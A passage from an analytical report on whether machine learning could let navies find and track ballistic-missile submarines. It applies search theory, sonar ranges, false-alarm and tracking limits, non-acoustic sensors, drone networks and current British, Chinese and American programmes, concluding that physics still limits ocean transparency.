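- t is the time spent searching.
- A is the area in which the target could be, with every point equally likely.

W v t is the area the searcher has swept. In any short period, the chance of finding the target is the newly swept area divided by A. If the target moves unpredictably, earlier sweeps don't improve that chance, because the target may have moved into water already searched. The chance of *not* having found it therefore shrinks by the same proportion every hour, which gives the exponential.

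Sweeping an area equal to A takes A / (W v), called the time constant, and has a 63% chance of finding the target. The chance rises to 95% after three time constants and 99% after more than four and a half, but never reaches 100%.

A searcher could do better against a stationary target by moving up and down in parallel strips, covering the whole area exactly once. This works badly against a moving submarine. In a square area of 600,000 square kilometres, each strip is about 775 km long, and a searching submarine moving at 10 km/h takes more than three days to cover it. In that time an SSBN moving at 4 km/h can travel 300 km, or fifteen times a sweep width of 20 km.

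### A campaign against five submarines

Stefanick applied this law to an American campaign against Russian or Chinese SSBNs. He assumed that five SSBNs patrolled five separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres each, and that the US Navy knew the boundaries and sent two SSNs to each. The SSNs searched at 10 km/h and detected everything within 10 km on either side, so W was 20 km. They had no false alarms, and nobody tried to stop them. Most of these assumptions favour the hunters.

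Two SSNs together sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so the time constant is 600,000 / 400 = 1,500 hours, or 62.5 days. After 60 days the chance of having found any particular SSBN is 62%, and the chance of having found all five is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. The chance that the SSNs have found only one or two is 28%. After 180 days the chance of having found all five is about 75%.

On average, the hunters find their first SSBN after 12.5 days and their last after 143 days, so they must track the first for about 130 days while they look for the others. If one SSN stayed to trail each SSBN and the other moved to a neighbouring area, the average time to find all five would fall to about 81 days, ignoring transit time.

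Suppose machine learning gives the SSNs' sonar a gain of 3 dB. That is slightly less than the 4 dB that Bossér and colleagues gained in simulation, and it fits Sanchez's expectation of incremental progress. Detection range and sweep width would then grow by a factor of 1.41 under spherical spreading and double under cylindrical spreading.

| Change | Time constant | All five found in 60 days | All five found in 180 days |
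|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 days | 9% | 75% |
| Sonar 3 dB better, spherical | 44 days | 23% | 92% |
| Sonar 3 dB better, cylindrical | 31 days | 45% | 98% |
| Sonar 3 dB better, SSBNs 3 dB quieter | 62.5 days | 9% | 75% |
| SSBNs 3 dB quieter, spherical | 88 days | 3% | 50% |
| SSBNs 3 dB quieter, cylindrical | 125 days | 1% | 26% |

A 3 dB gain for the hunters matters more when they are searching for a whole fleet than for a single submarine. Under spherical spreading, it raises the chance of finding one particular SSBN within 60 days from 62% to 74%, but it multiplies the chance of finding all five by two and a half. The gain disappears if the SSBNs become 3 dB quieter.

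The formula multiplies sweep width by the number of searchers, so a 3 dB gain has the same effect as adding four SSNs to the original ten under spherical spreading, or ten under cylindrical spreading. The US Navy had 50 SSNs in 2022 and would need them for other work in a war.

None of this makes a quick strike feasible. The chance of finding all five within one week is about one in 75,000, or about one in 3,000 with a 3 dB gain under cylindrical spreading. Stefanick estimates that American SSBNs have patrol areas about ten times as large, which makes the search ten times as long.

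A search planner could help by shrinking A. If intelligence correctly ruled out half of each patrol area, the time constant would fall to 31 days, the same reduction that a 3 dB gain achieves under cylindrical spreading. Learned planners exist for other kinds of search. *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error to route a drone over a map showing where a lost person is likely to be, and cites earlier work by Ewers and colleagues in which such planners beat analytical ones. But a planner gains by visiting the most likely places first, so a map on which every place is equally likely doesn't help it. A wrong map is worse, because the planner then concentrates on the wrong places. SSBN commanders have every reason to avoid predictable patrols, so each side would be planning against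 the other.

### Is ten kilometres realistic?

Navies keep real detection ranges secret, but Wang, Kong and colleagues calculated how far away American sonars could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide from the East China Sea to the Pacific. Their 2021 Chinese study, which Stefanick quotes, covered SOSUS and the SQR-19, an array towed behind a ship. Broadband detection picks up the submarine's overall hiss, and narrowband detection picks up its tones.

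| Sonar | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQR-19 towed array | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| SQR-19 towed array | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| SOSUS seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| SOSUS seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The ranges vary so much because noise and transmission loss in the strait vary. Stefanick chose 10 km, towards the low end, because his search areas include shallower water, where sound usually carries less well. But an SSBN on patrol moves slowly, and the towed array never detects a slow submarine as far away as 10 km.

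With a detection range of 6 km, the time constant rises to 104 days, and the chance of finding all five SSBNs in 180 days falls from 75% to 38%. With a range of 3 km, the chance falls to 6%, and a 3 dB gain with spherical spreading would raise it to only 17%. The assumed range therefore matters more than any plausible gain from machine learning. Submarines quieter than those in the study would shorten the range further.

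Fixed arrays do better, and at a strait they don't have to search, because submarines must pass through it. If each array had a range of 30 km on either side, five would span the Miyako Strait. With a range of 5 km, it would take 25. The arrays wouldn't detect an SSBN that stays in its bastion, because it never crosses the strait.

### Most contacts are false

Stefanick's example leaves out false alarms, which matter because real submarines are so rare. Each of his SSNs comes across an SSBN about once in 3,000 hours of searching. If its detector makes a million decisions an hour with a false alarm rate of one in a million, it will also produce about 3,000 false contacts in that time, so each contact has about a 0.03% chance of being a submarine.

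According to Stefanick, the delay from investigating false contacts depends roughly on the number of them per hour multiplied by the hours each takes to dismiss. If the product is much less than one, false contacts barely slow the search. If an SSN meets one false contact per hour of searching and takes half an hour to dismiss it, the product is 0.5, and the SSN spends a third of its time on false contacts. The time constant then grows from 62.5 to 94 days, and the chance of finding all five SSBNs within 60 days drops from 9% to about 2%.

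A better classifier can recover most of that loss. If it automatically dismisses 90% of the false contacts but also 5% of the real ones, the time constant falls to 69 days and the 60-day chance rises to about 7%. This speeds up the search almost as much as a 3 dB gain would under spherical spreading, without extending the sonar's detection range.

The hunters could instead use the classifier to make the detector more sensitive, accepting ten times as many alarms and letting the classifier discard nine in ten. The crew's workload would stay the same. For a signal ten times as strong as the noise, this would raise the chance of detection from 28% to 33%, according to the detection formula from the first section. Improving the signal by about 0.6 dB would have the same effect, so in this example the classifier is much more useful for saving time.

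It is uncertain whether classifiers this good exist. The best public networks put only about two-thirds of unfamiliar ships into the right broad class, and those ships were loud. Rejecting whales and fishing boats may be easier than sorting ships, but the faint contacts that an SSN investigates are harder to classify, and a hider can add false contacts.

### Picking up a lost submarine

A hunter often knows where an SSBN was but not where it is. For example, a seabed array may detect it briefly when the nearest SSN is several hours away. Philip Morse's *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem* (1977) analyses the search that follows.

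If the submarine can move at a speed u in any direction, and the search starts after a delay T₀, then after searching for a time t the submarine may be anywhere in a circle of area πu²(T₀ + t)². By then the searcher has swept W v t. The share of the circle that the searcher has covered is largest when t equals T₀, and at that moment it is

W v / (4π u² T₀)

After that, the circle grows faster than the searcher can cover it. An SSN sweeping 200 square kilometres an hour, looking for an SSBN that can move at 5 km/h, covers at most 32% of the circle if it arrives two hours late, 6% if it arrives ten hours late, and less than 3% if it arrives a day late. Morse showed that spiralling outwards from the last known position, where the target is most likely to be, does somewhat better, but with the same pattern of diminishing returns.

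Machine learning could help by reducing the delay. Halving it is worth as much as doubling the sweep width, so software that recognises a contact and passes it on within minutes may be more valuable than software that detects contacts slightly further away. The submarine can respond by speeding up. Doubling its speed, u, cuts the covered share to a quarter but also makes the submarine noisier.

### Assigning contacts to tracks

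Hunters who can't stay close to each SSBN have to piece its movements together from occasional contacts. The area of uncertainty around each track shrinks with every new contact and grows in between. Atkinson pointed out that the time taken to process and transmit a contact adds to this uncertainty, just as the gap between observations does (in *Surveillance and Target Tracking*, a workshop volume edited by Athans, Davenport and colleagues, 1981).

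The tracker then has to match contacts to tracks. With five tracks and five new contacts, there are 1,546 possible matchings, because any target may have gone undetected and any contact may be false. Three rounds of contacts allow more than three billion combinations. Practical trackers reduce the number by considering, for each track, only the contacts that fall inside its area of uncertainty.

A tracker can match a new contact to a known submarine if the area the submarine could have reached is small. An SSBN that can move at 5 km/h may be anywhere within 30 km of its last known position after six hours, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. At one false contact per 10,000 square kilometres, that area holds 0.3 false contacts on average, and the tracker usually picks the right one. After 24 hours the area is sixteen times as large and holds 4.5 false contacts on average, so the submarine,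 if the sensors detected it at all, is one of five or six candidates.

A tracker that picks a false contact moves its estimate to the wrong place and looks for the next contact there. Above a certain density of false alarms, each error makes the next more likely, and the tracker loses the submarine. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that this happens even with unlimited computing power. He gives no general figure for the limit, because it depends on the sensors, the sea and the target's behaviour. Tracking also gets worse as the probability of detection falls or the target's speed rises. The tracking algorithm controls none of these factors.

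Learning therefore helps most by giving the tracker better contacts. Atkinson noted that being able to tell signatures apart lowers the effective density of targets by a simple factor. In the 24-hour example, a classifier that rejects nine in ten false contacts would cut their number from 4.5 to 0.45, about the density at which tracking starts to work again. Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit on radar in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*. They kept a classical tracker but fed it contacts from a neural network instead of a standard constant false alarm rate detector, and tracking improved in every scenario they tried.

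### Tracking before detecting

Track-before-detect, the method that Bossér and colleagues used, avoids some of these problems, but their sea trial shows why it is hard to do. One version of their tracker learned how noise varied over time but assumed that it followed a bell curve. It detected the underwater drone at about 325 metres, then lost it for a while. When the researchers allowed for occasional loud bursts, the tracker detected the drone at 390 metres and held it. The three other trackers they tested all lost the target or started false tracks, because a tracker that doesn't allow for bursts registers them as targets.

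*A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) deals with a similar problem in active sonar, where echoes arriving by several paths create false detections and the target's weak echo can fall below the detection threshold. The proposed tracker works on the raw data and keeps updating its model of the background, but the test used simulated sound propagation.

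Newer methods learn while they track. *Normalizing Flow for Neural-Enhanced Track-Before-Detect* (Wei, Rao and Meyer, 2026) describes one such network, which learns without labelled examples to predict how strong a target's signal should be at each position. In 100 simulated runs, two radars followed up to five objects in a square 50 metres across. The learned tracker made smaller errors than an ordinary track-before-detect system, which beat two systems that detected targets before tracking them.

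This approach could reduce domain shift in sonar, since the tracker would learn local conditions while tracking. The evidence so far comes from an easy simulation, in which the signal weakened smoothly with distance according to one equation, and the network recovered that equation. Sound in the sea behaves much less regularly, and Wei and colleagues left tests on real data for later.

Track-before-detect also needs more communication. A sensor that detects first can send a short report with a position and a time, but a network that tracks first has to share much of its raw data. Bossér and colleagues' eight hydrophones each produced 375 samples a second after filtering, or 48 kilobits a second in total at 16 bits a sample. *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc Networks-Based Multi-Target Tracking Based on Scene-Adaptive Embodied Intelligence* (2026) assumes an underwater acoustic link with a fifth of that capacity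 and a range of only 300 metres. A submarine can process its own data on board, but a network spread over a sea would need cables, or its sensors would have to surface and use radio.

### Trailing

The surest way to keep track of an SSBN is to follow it, ideally from the moment it leaves port, so that there is no need to search for it. American SSNs did this to Soviet SSBNs during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled in an interview that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

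An SSN that trails another submarine secretly must use passive sonar, which gives it only the target's bearing. If the SSN holds a steady course, a submarine 5 km away moving at a relative speed of 4 km/h produces the same sequence of bearings as one 10 km away on a parallel path at a relative speed of 8 km/h. No algorithm, learned or otherwise, can use those bearings to tell the two apart. The SSN has to turn, after which the two submarines would produce different bearings.

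A submarine trailing an SSBN by bearings alone has to zigzag, so it must move faster than its target. If it zigzags at 45 degrees to the SSBN's course, it travels 1.4 times as far, so following an SSBN at 5 knots takes about 7 knots. It also has to stay unheard, and submarines get louder as they speed up. American SSNs could do this in the Cold War because they were much quieter than their targets. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Without it, he considers trailing by bearings alone too unreliable for long patrols.

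The SSBN can also lead a pursuing SSN past friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Friendly forces can then wait for the SSN at a planned location instead of carrying out a difficult search.

Better sonar processing would let an SSN trail from further away, where the SSBN is less likely to hear it. But an SSBN can fit the same software to its own sonar and hear the SSN from further away too. Researchers have used neural networks to estimate the distance to cargo ships from their sound. Similar networks might let an SSN make fewer of the turns it uses to work out its distance from the SSBN.

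Several hunters can fix a target's position by crossing their bearings, without any of them zigzagging. Learned control of underwater drones is an active research subject. In *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc Networks-Based Multi-Target Tracking*, twelve simulated drones following four targets kept 84% tracking accuracy when the researchers added disturbances. *Multi-AUV Ad-hoc network-based Target Tracking* (2026) describes another learned controller, tested in simulation with up to ten drones and three targets. Both studies used about three drones per target and began with the drones already close enough to follow it.

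## Magnetic, satellite and drone-borne sensors, and the networks that join them

A submarine that makes almost no sound still distorts the Earth's magnetic field, leaves a wake, reflects light and warms the water. Quieting hides none of these traces, so detecting them might get around the limits of sonar. Most fade out within about a kilometre, or weaken sharply when an SSBN moves slowly at depth. Machine learning could still help by combining several weak traces, but that requires getting data out of the sea.

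| Signature | What the sensor measures | Reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | Distortion of the Earth's field by a steel hull | About 1 km; some claim 6 km | Natural magnetic noise |
| Electric | Currents between different metals on the hull | Tens of metres | Range |
| Surface wake | Roughness of the sea, by radar | From orbit, for fast and shallow submarines | Slow, deep patrols |
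| Reflected light | Laser pulses scattered back | 200 metres down at best | Cloud, power, narrow coverage |
| Heat | Temperature of the sea surface | The surface only | Dilution |

### Magnetic fields

An aircraft flying low over the sea can use a magnetometer to measure a submarine's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick puts the range at about 1 km from the sensor to the hull, so the aircraft's altitude and the submarine's depth both count towards it. An aircraft 100 metres above the water is 400 metres from a submarine directly below it at a depth of 300 metres.

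The magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, so signal power falls as 1/R⁶ and the loss in decibels is 60 log₁₀ R, three times the loss from spherical spreading of sound. Doubling the detection range therefore takes 18 dB for a magnetometer, compared with 6 dB for a sonar. The 4 dB that Bossér and colleagues gained with a better noise model would extend a sonar's range by 58% but a magnetometer's by only 17%. Better algorithms therefore add much less range in magnetic detection than in sonar.

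The most-quoted challenge to the 1 km figure is a claim that quantum magnetometers can detect submarines at 6 km, for which Stefanick cites Kubiak's *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (2020). Warrior Maven's *Could this technology make stealth submarines obsolete* traces a 6 km figure to a *New Scientist* article about a Chinese array of SQUIDs, superconducting sensors that respond to extremely weak magnetic fields. The researchers estimated that such a device could detect a submarine 6 km away, but the figure did not come from a sea trial.

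Extending the range from 1 km to 6 km means detecting a field 6³, or 216, times weaker, a difference of 47 dB. A sensitive instrument is not enough, because waves, iron-bearing rock, wrecks and electric currents in the upper atmosphere also produce magnetic signals. The Chinese team used several SQUIDs to cancel this background, and the physicist David Caplin told *New Scientist* that better noise suppression could extend the range further. The range therefore depends on how well the system can predict the noise, which a learned model might improve.

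If true, the claim would matter a great deal, because aircraft are fast. At 400 km/h and with a range of 1 km, the aircraft described above sweeps a strip 1.8 km wide, or about 730 square kilometres an hour. With a range of 6 km, it would sweep about 4,800 square kilometres an hour, 24 times as much as one of the SSNs in Stefanick's campaign. With a range of 500 metres, which is closer to what Warrior Maven gives for ordinary detectors, it would sweep 240 square kilometres an hour.

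Stefanick objects that a more sensitive magnetometer is easier to deceive. A magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so an object 1 km away with 1/216 of a submarine's magnetic strength produces as strong a field as the submarine does at 6 km. An aircraft could partly tell them apart, because the nearer object's field rises and falls more quickly as the aircraft passes. Wrecks and rocks cause the same confusion even when nobody has placed a decoy. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* also concludes that quantum sensors won't make SSBNs vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence.

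Machine learning has produced few results in this field so far. In February 2025 the US Navy gave the American company Charles River Analytics a $1 million contract for MAGNETO, an AI system to classify submarines from magnetometer data, according to the defence blog post *CIA's TERRIFYING "Ghost Murmur" Weapon in Iran EXPLAINED* (2026). The contract funds development and does not show that the system works. It makes sense to use a classifier to tell submarines from wrecks, but this would not remove the limit that the cube law puts on detection range.

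### Electric fields and gravity

Different metals on a hull act like a weak battery in salt water, and the current between them creates an electric field. Stefanick cites studies in which natural noise masks this field beyond tens of metres. That range is too short for searching, but it suits a sea mine, which only has to detect submarines that come close.

Submarines are hard to detect by their gravity, even though nothing can shield it. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so its overall pull barely differs from that of the water. Ships and aircraft also measure gravity with a resolution of only 1 to 10 km. At that scale a submarine is hard to distinguish from a feature of the seabed, such as the sand waves more than 15 metres high in the Taiwan Strait.

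### Wakes seen by radar

A moving submarine stirs the water behind it. In water layered by temperature and salinity, it also creates internal waves, which travel along the boundaries between layers. Some of this disturbance can reach the surface and slightly change its roughness or currents. Synthetic aperture radar measures that roughness, even at night or through cloud.

The radar simulates a very long antenna by combining echoes collected as it moves, on the assumption that the scene stays still. Water moving towards or away from the radar therefore appears in the wrong place. The error is the water's speed multiplied by the radar's distance and divided by the radar's own speed. Ordinary waves move water at around 1 metre a second, so a satellite 700 km away and travelling at 7 km/s shows that water about 100 metres out of place. This smears fine patterns such as a faint wake.

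American and Soviet scientists worked on detecting submarine wakes by radar from the 1970s. Stefanick cites a more recent Chinese simulation, by Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin (2017), in which radar could detect a submerged body's wake under suitable conditions. The chance of detection fell sharply when the body was slow or deep, when the wind was high, or when the radar was far away relative to its speed. SSBNs on patrol move slowly and stay deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite radar could detect them reliably with few false alarms, though he thinks radar might detect a fast SSN in shallow water.

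Neural networks are good at finding patterns in images, but training data is scarce here, as it is in sonar. Few people outside navies have images of the sea in which they know a submerged submarine was present. Simulated wakes would have the same weakness as simulated sonar data.

Even if a satellite detected a submarine, the position would soon be out of date. Stefanick estimates that satellites can revisit most of the ocean every few hours. A submarine moving at five knots covers 37 km in four hours, and a searcher would then have to find a wake in the next image and match it to the same submarine.

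### Lasers and heat

A lidar fires short laser pulses into the sea and times the light that comes back. CSIS's *Non acoustic submarine detection*, a primer from a Washington think tank, gives a reach of 200 metres, citing a US Navy mine-hunting laser and expectations for Guanlan, a Chinese ocean-science satellite project. That figure is generous, given how quickly seawater absorbs light, and US ballistic-missile submarines can dive deeper still, below 240 metres. Guanlan's scientists worried foreign analysts by describing it as a step towards a "transparent ocean" down to roughly the thermocline, the layer where the water cools quickly with depth. They aimed to measure properties such as chlorophyll, a task that doesn't require frequent passes or fine detail.

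Stefanick calculated how much laser power a satellite would need to find submarines. A low satellite moves at about 7,000 metres a second. To place three pulses on a submarine about 10 metres wide, it has to fire around 2,000 pulses a second. Each pulse needs at least 1 joule for enough light to return to orbit, so the laser must emit about 2 kilowatts, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons.

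That laser traces only one line across the sea. Suppose it detects every submarine the line crosses, and every submarine lies broadside to the line, so the sweep width is the hull's full length of 170 metres. The satellite then covers 1.2 square kilometres a second and needs more than 13 years to cover an area equal to the Earth's surface. Scanning from side to side would widen the strip but require proportionally more power. Clouds also block the light, and they cover between 50% and almost 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average.

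A submarine's heat signal is even fainter. If a submarine at five knots released 20 megawatts of waste heat into a wake as wide as its hull, the water would warm by about 0.014°C, and by less as the wake spread and mixed. Infrared satellites measure only the surface, where sun, wind, rain and currents also change the temperature. New Space Economy notes that satellites in general might see only a surface disturbance that analysts interpret as a possible submarine. The CSIS primer says new technology has done little to help detect heat, paint flakes or radioactive traces.

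Sanchez reviewed quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. If he is right, the argument for non-acoustic sensors depends on what they add when combined.

### Combining weak clues

Advocates of AI in ASW often want to use it to combine data from different sensors. David Stupples argues that AI could fuse data from many sources into one picture and predict where submarines will go, according to a 2025 Asia Times summary of his article in *The Conversation*. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that hunters struggle to sort more data, and messier data, than people can handle, rather than lacking good sensors.

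Data fusion can be very powerful. For example, one of Stefanick's patrol areas of 600,000 square kilometres could be divided into 6,000 squares, with an SSBN in one of them. Three sensors check each square. Each sensor has a 50% chance of raising an alarm in the submarine's square and a 1% chance in an empty one.

A single sensor produces about 60 false alarms, so any one alarm has less than a 1% chance of being the submarine. If the three sensors make their errors independently, all three raise a false alarm together in only one empty square in a million, and a triple alarm is the submarine about 95% of the time. However, all three detect the submarine on only one look in eight. A good fusion system avoids much of that loss by multiplying the likelihood ratios from the three sensors, Λ₁ × Λ₂ × Λ₃, and raising an alarm when the product is high enough, even if not every sensor has raised one.

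Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose that half of each sensor's false alarms come from something that sets off all three, such as a merchant ship, which makes noise, contains a lot of steel and leaves a wake. There would then be about 30 false triple alarms across the area, and a triple alarm would have a 0.4% chance of being the submarine. This is half the chance for an alarm from one sensor, because agreement among the sensors would now be a sign of a merchant ship.

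Fusion can deal with false alarms from merchant ships, since satellites detect the ships easily and their positions can account for the alarms. Misses that several sensors share are harder to fix. An SSBN that goes slowly and deep weakens both its sound and its surface wake. A storm makes the sea noisier, roughens the surface that the radar scans and brings cloud that blocks the laser. The magnetic signature is useful here because it doesn't depend on speed or weather, though it can be detected only at short range.

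A machine-learning model could learn how the sensors' errors are correlated, but it would need recordings of the same submarine made by all the sensors at the same time. Those must be even rarer than sonar recordings of submarines, which navies already have too few of.

### Getting the data out of the water

Sensors on land or in the air share data by radio, which fails within metres under water. A submerged sensor can send sound, use a cable, or surface to transmit by radio. Sound travels slowly and carries little data, and a submarine may hear it. Cables carry a lot of data but are fixed in place. Surfacing exposes the sensor and interrupts its monitoring.

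Delay is the smaller problem. Sound travels 10 km through seawater in about seven seconds, so a message relayed over 1,000 km in 10 km hops would arrive in about 11 minutes, plus processing time. An SSBN at five knots moves less than 2 km in 11 minutes.

Capacity matters more, because a typical drone's acoustic link can't carry the raw data from even a small array. A neural network on board can reduce the data to a contact report with a time, a position and a confidence score. The report needs perhaps 200 bits, which the link could send in a fiftieth of a second. This data reduction is one of the more valuable uses of machine learning in an undersea network.

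Short reports make fusion less effective because they leave out the weak clues that fusion is meant to combine. The quieter the submarine, the more raw data the sensors need to share and the less useful a short report is.

*AI below the waterline* (Brookings, September 2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, applies limits of this kind to the "kill web", in which many sensors and weapons share data and reroute it when a link fails. Chinese military theorists favour kill webs because an ordinary kill chain, from detection to attack, breaks if any link does. Jones and Victor accept that the AI revolution is real but argue that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. According to the summary of the report in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven kill webs, so stealth rather than connectivity will decide who has the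 advantage under water.

Jones told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physical limits restrict how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with a distant underwater drone. Furgolle (2026), in a paper for the French think tank IFRI, also names communications and endurance as the two main weaknesses of underwater drones. Submariners have the same problem with communications. The head of the US Navy's undersea warfare development centre told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the aim is to share a common picture "without giving up our stealth".

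The argument is strongest for mobile sensors that have to stay hidden far from home. It is much weaker for a cabled seabed array, which can send raw data ashore continuously, as SOSUS did during the Cold War. Physical limits are therefore a stronger argument against an ocean-wide web of silent drones than against a dense network in waters that a navy controls.

### Why trailing might take 100,000 drones

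Stefanick's estimate for a drone network begins with energy supply. He cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy, which calculated that a large UUV with an improved hydrogen-oxygen power source could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h (five knots). At the slower speed, the trip would take about 12 days.

A UUV zigzagging behind an SSBN that is moving at five knots must travel at about seven. Interpolating between the two figures gives a range of around 1,300 km at that speed, or about four days of travel. Trailing the SSBN through one 70-day patrol would take some 17 UUVs in succession, before counting the energy each uses to get there and back.

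Diesel fuel stores more energy, and StrategyPage's *Submarines* puts the range of Boeing's Orca, a 16-metre drone, at 12,000 km. But the Orca has to run its generators on or near the surface, and they are noisy. Stefanick concludes that a drone powered by a small reactor and quiet enough for the job would cost nearly as much as an SSN and do less.

A relay therefore needs a fresh drone near the SSBN each time the old one runs low. The SSBN chooses the route, so the handover could happen anywhere. Stefanick assumes that the drones can call each other over 10 km, and that the SSBN may be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres. With one drone at each point of a grid spaced 10 km apart, each covers 100 square kilometres, and

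N = A / d² = 10,000,000 / 10² = 100,000

where A is the patrol area and d is the range of the link. This leaves out the drones in repair or in transit. He also regards 10 km as a high figure, because it takes a loud transmitter that the SSBN could hear.

| Range of the link | UUVs needed for 10 million km² |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 10,000,000 |
| 10 km | 100,000 |
| 30 km | 11,000 |
| 100 km | 1,000 |

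The number depends on the square of the communication range, and hardly at all on the drones' autonomy. Better autonomy would make each drone more useful but would not enable the drones to communicate with one another.

The figure of 100,000 applies to a network that communicates only under water. If a trailing drone could release a buoy that floats up and radios a satellite, it could call a replacement from much further away, and the total might fall to the hundreds or low thousands. But the radio signal might give the trail away, and the replacement would arrive with little energy left, since a drone hurrying at 19 km/h can travel only 560 km. Each drone would also still have to keep track of a quiet SSBN with passive sonar. Stefanick doubts that drones can do this for long, partly because the noise of a small vehicle's own machinery interferes with its hydrophones.

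Covering defended waters takes fewer drones. He puts the Russian and Chinese patrol areas at roughly 3 million square kilometres each, and the same 10 km grid over an area that size takes 30,000 drones. A navy working near its own coast can also add cables and charging stations.

### What navies are building

Britain announced the newest large project, Atlantic Net, on 10 November 2026. The Ministry of Defence will spend £90 million on this network of underwater sensors, uncrewed vessels and AI analysis to track Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, according to *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026). The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity will help develop and run it for the Royal Navy. Ministers expect it to start operating in 2027.

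Atlantic Net is the first operational phase of Atlantic Bastion, a wider programme that combines drones with crewed warships and submarines. One aim of the programme is to protect Britain's SSBNs, but it isn't a bastion in the usual sense of a defended area where SSBNs patrol. The government says the network is meant to give warships and attack submarines earlier warning, and has given no detection range or false alarm rate. The £90 million budget fits that purpose, since it would come to only £900 per drone if spread over Stefanick's 100,000 drones.

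China's programme is older and larger. According to Clark (2025), a student paper, the China State Shipbuilding Corporation presented an "Underwater Great Wall" for the South China Sea in 2015. The system joins seabed hydrophones, buoys and autonomous vehicles by fibre-optic cable and connects them to naval command centres on Hainan island. In 2017 Chinese state media reported a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

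The broader "Transparent Ocean" strategy has five layers: satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a central data centre. Graham and Singer write in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that it is meant to cover the western Pacific from the seabed to space. They regard a Chinese-Russian exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025 as an early demonstration, because the two navies shared ocean data and ship and aircraft tracks in real time. But sharing tracks between ships is much easier than collecting them from silent sensors on the seabed. The planned cables and docking stations, where drones could recharge without surfacing, would deal more directly with the limits on energy and communication.

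China also showed two very large underwater drones, the HSU100 and the AJX002, at a parade in September 2025. Sullivan (2026), another student paper, counts at least five such models in service or development. Jones told O'Connor there is no real way to know whether the drones China has shown are operational or "a form of misdirection".

American specialists disagree more about how fast China will progress than about whether it will. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional advisory commission that China wants to challenge American undersea power with these technologies but cannot yet do so. He said China could end up ahead in fielding them because it has more industrial capacity and accepts imperfect systems more readily. Erickson (2026), in a statement to the same commission, expected China's submarine force to get better at ASW over the next several years, although its main task is still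 attacking surface ships.

The United States has had more trouble with large drones. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, found that the Orca was running about five years late. DARPA's Manta Ray, a large drone designed for long missions, is about a decade from operational use. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose the defence company Anduril to build another extra-large drone. Jones told O'Connor that the American record was "stop/start/re-start/stop" and that the country has no major operational programme for large UUVs.

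Smaller vehicles have done better. The US Naval Oceanographic Office aims to have more than 50 gliders at sea worldwide, according to *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026). A glider moves by changing its buoyancy, which uses little energy. These gliders collect data for models that forecast underwater conditions, which helps sonar crews predict how far they can hear. The data would also reduce domain shift in learned detectors, so gliders can help detection without finding submarines themselves.

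Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects growing drone fleets to make the seabed more transparent over time. But drones are vulnerable. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have captured two American drones in the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026.

### The claim of a 5% survival chance

Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, published in the *South China Morning Post* in September 2025, describes a study led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The study had appeared the month before in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Its AI system combines data from sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar with the temperature and salinity of the water. The system continually updates its estimate of where the submarine may be and recommends what the crew should do next.

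DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that, in computer simulations, the system located its target in about 95% of runs, even when the submarine zigzagged or used decoys and drones. The 5% figure is the share of runs in which the system did not find the submarine.

The result of a simulated hunt depends on the detection range its designers give the sonobuoys. If the true range is half as long, covering the same area takes four times as many buoys. The simulation also has no domain shift unless the designers add it, because the simulated sea matches the model's assumptions.

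Helicopters also normally drop buoys around a contact from another sensor rather than search an ocean. If the simulated hunts began that way, the 95% applies only after something else has found the submarine. An attacker with a 95% chance against each of five SSBNs would get all five 77% of the time. If other sensors supplied a starting contact for each boat only half the time, the chance of getting all five would fall to about 2%.

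Asia Times reported different objections from Edward Black and Kaushal of RUSI, who said such a result would take several layers of connected active and passive sensors and, presumably, a large amount of data on the target submarines' signatures. They saw nothing in the reports to establish that China has developed and tested the sensors, processing and undersea communications to the necessary standard. Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare expert affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that expecting a fully networked system seemed optimistic.

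Black and Kaushal did take the intention seriously, and read the publicity as a signal that China means to close its nearby waters to foreign submarines. Fusion is most likely to work there, because cables can carry the data and helicopters can operate from shore. American SSBNs don't need to enter those waters, because they have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to patrol.

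## Using machine learning to make submarines quieter

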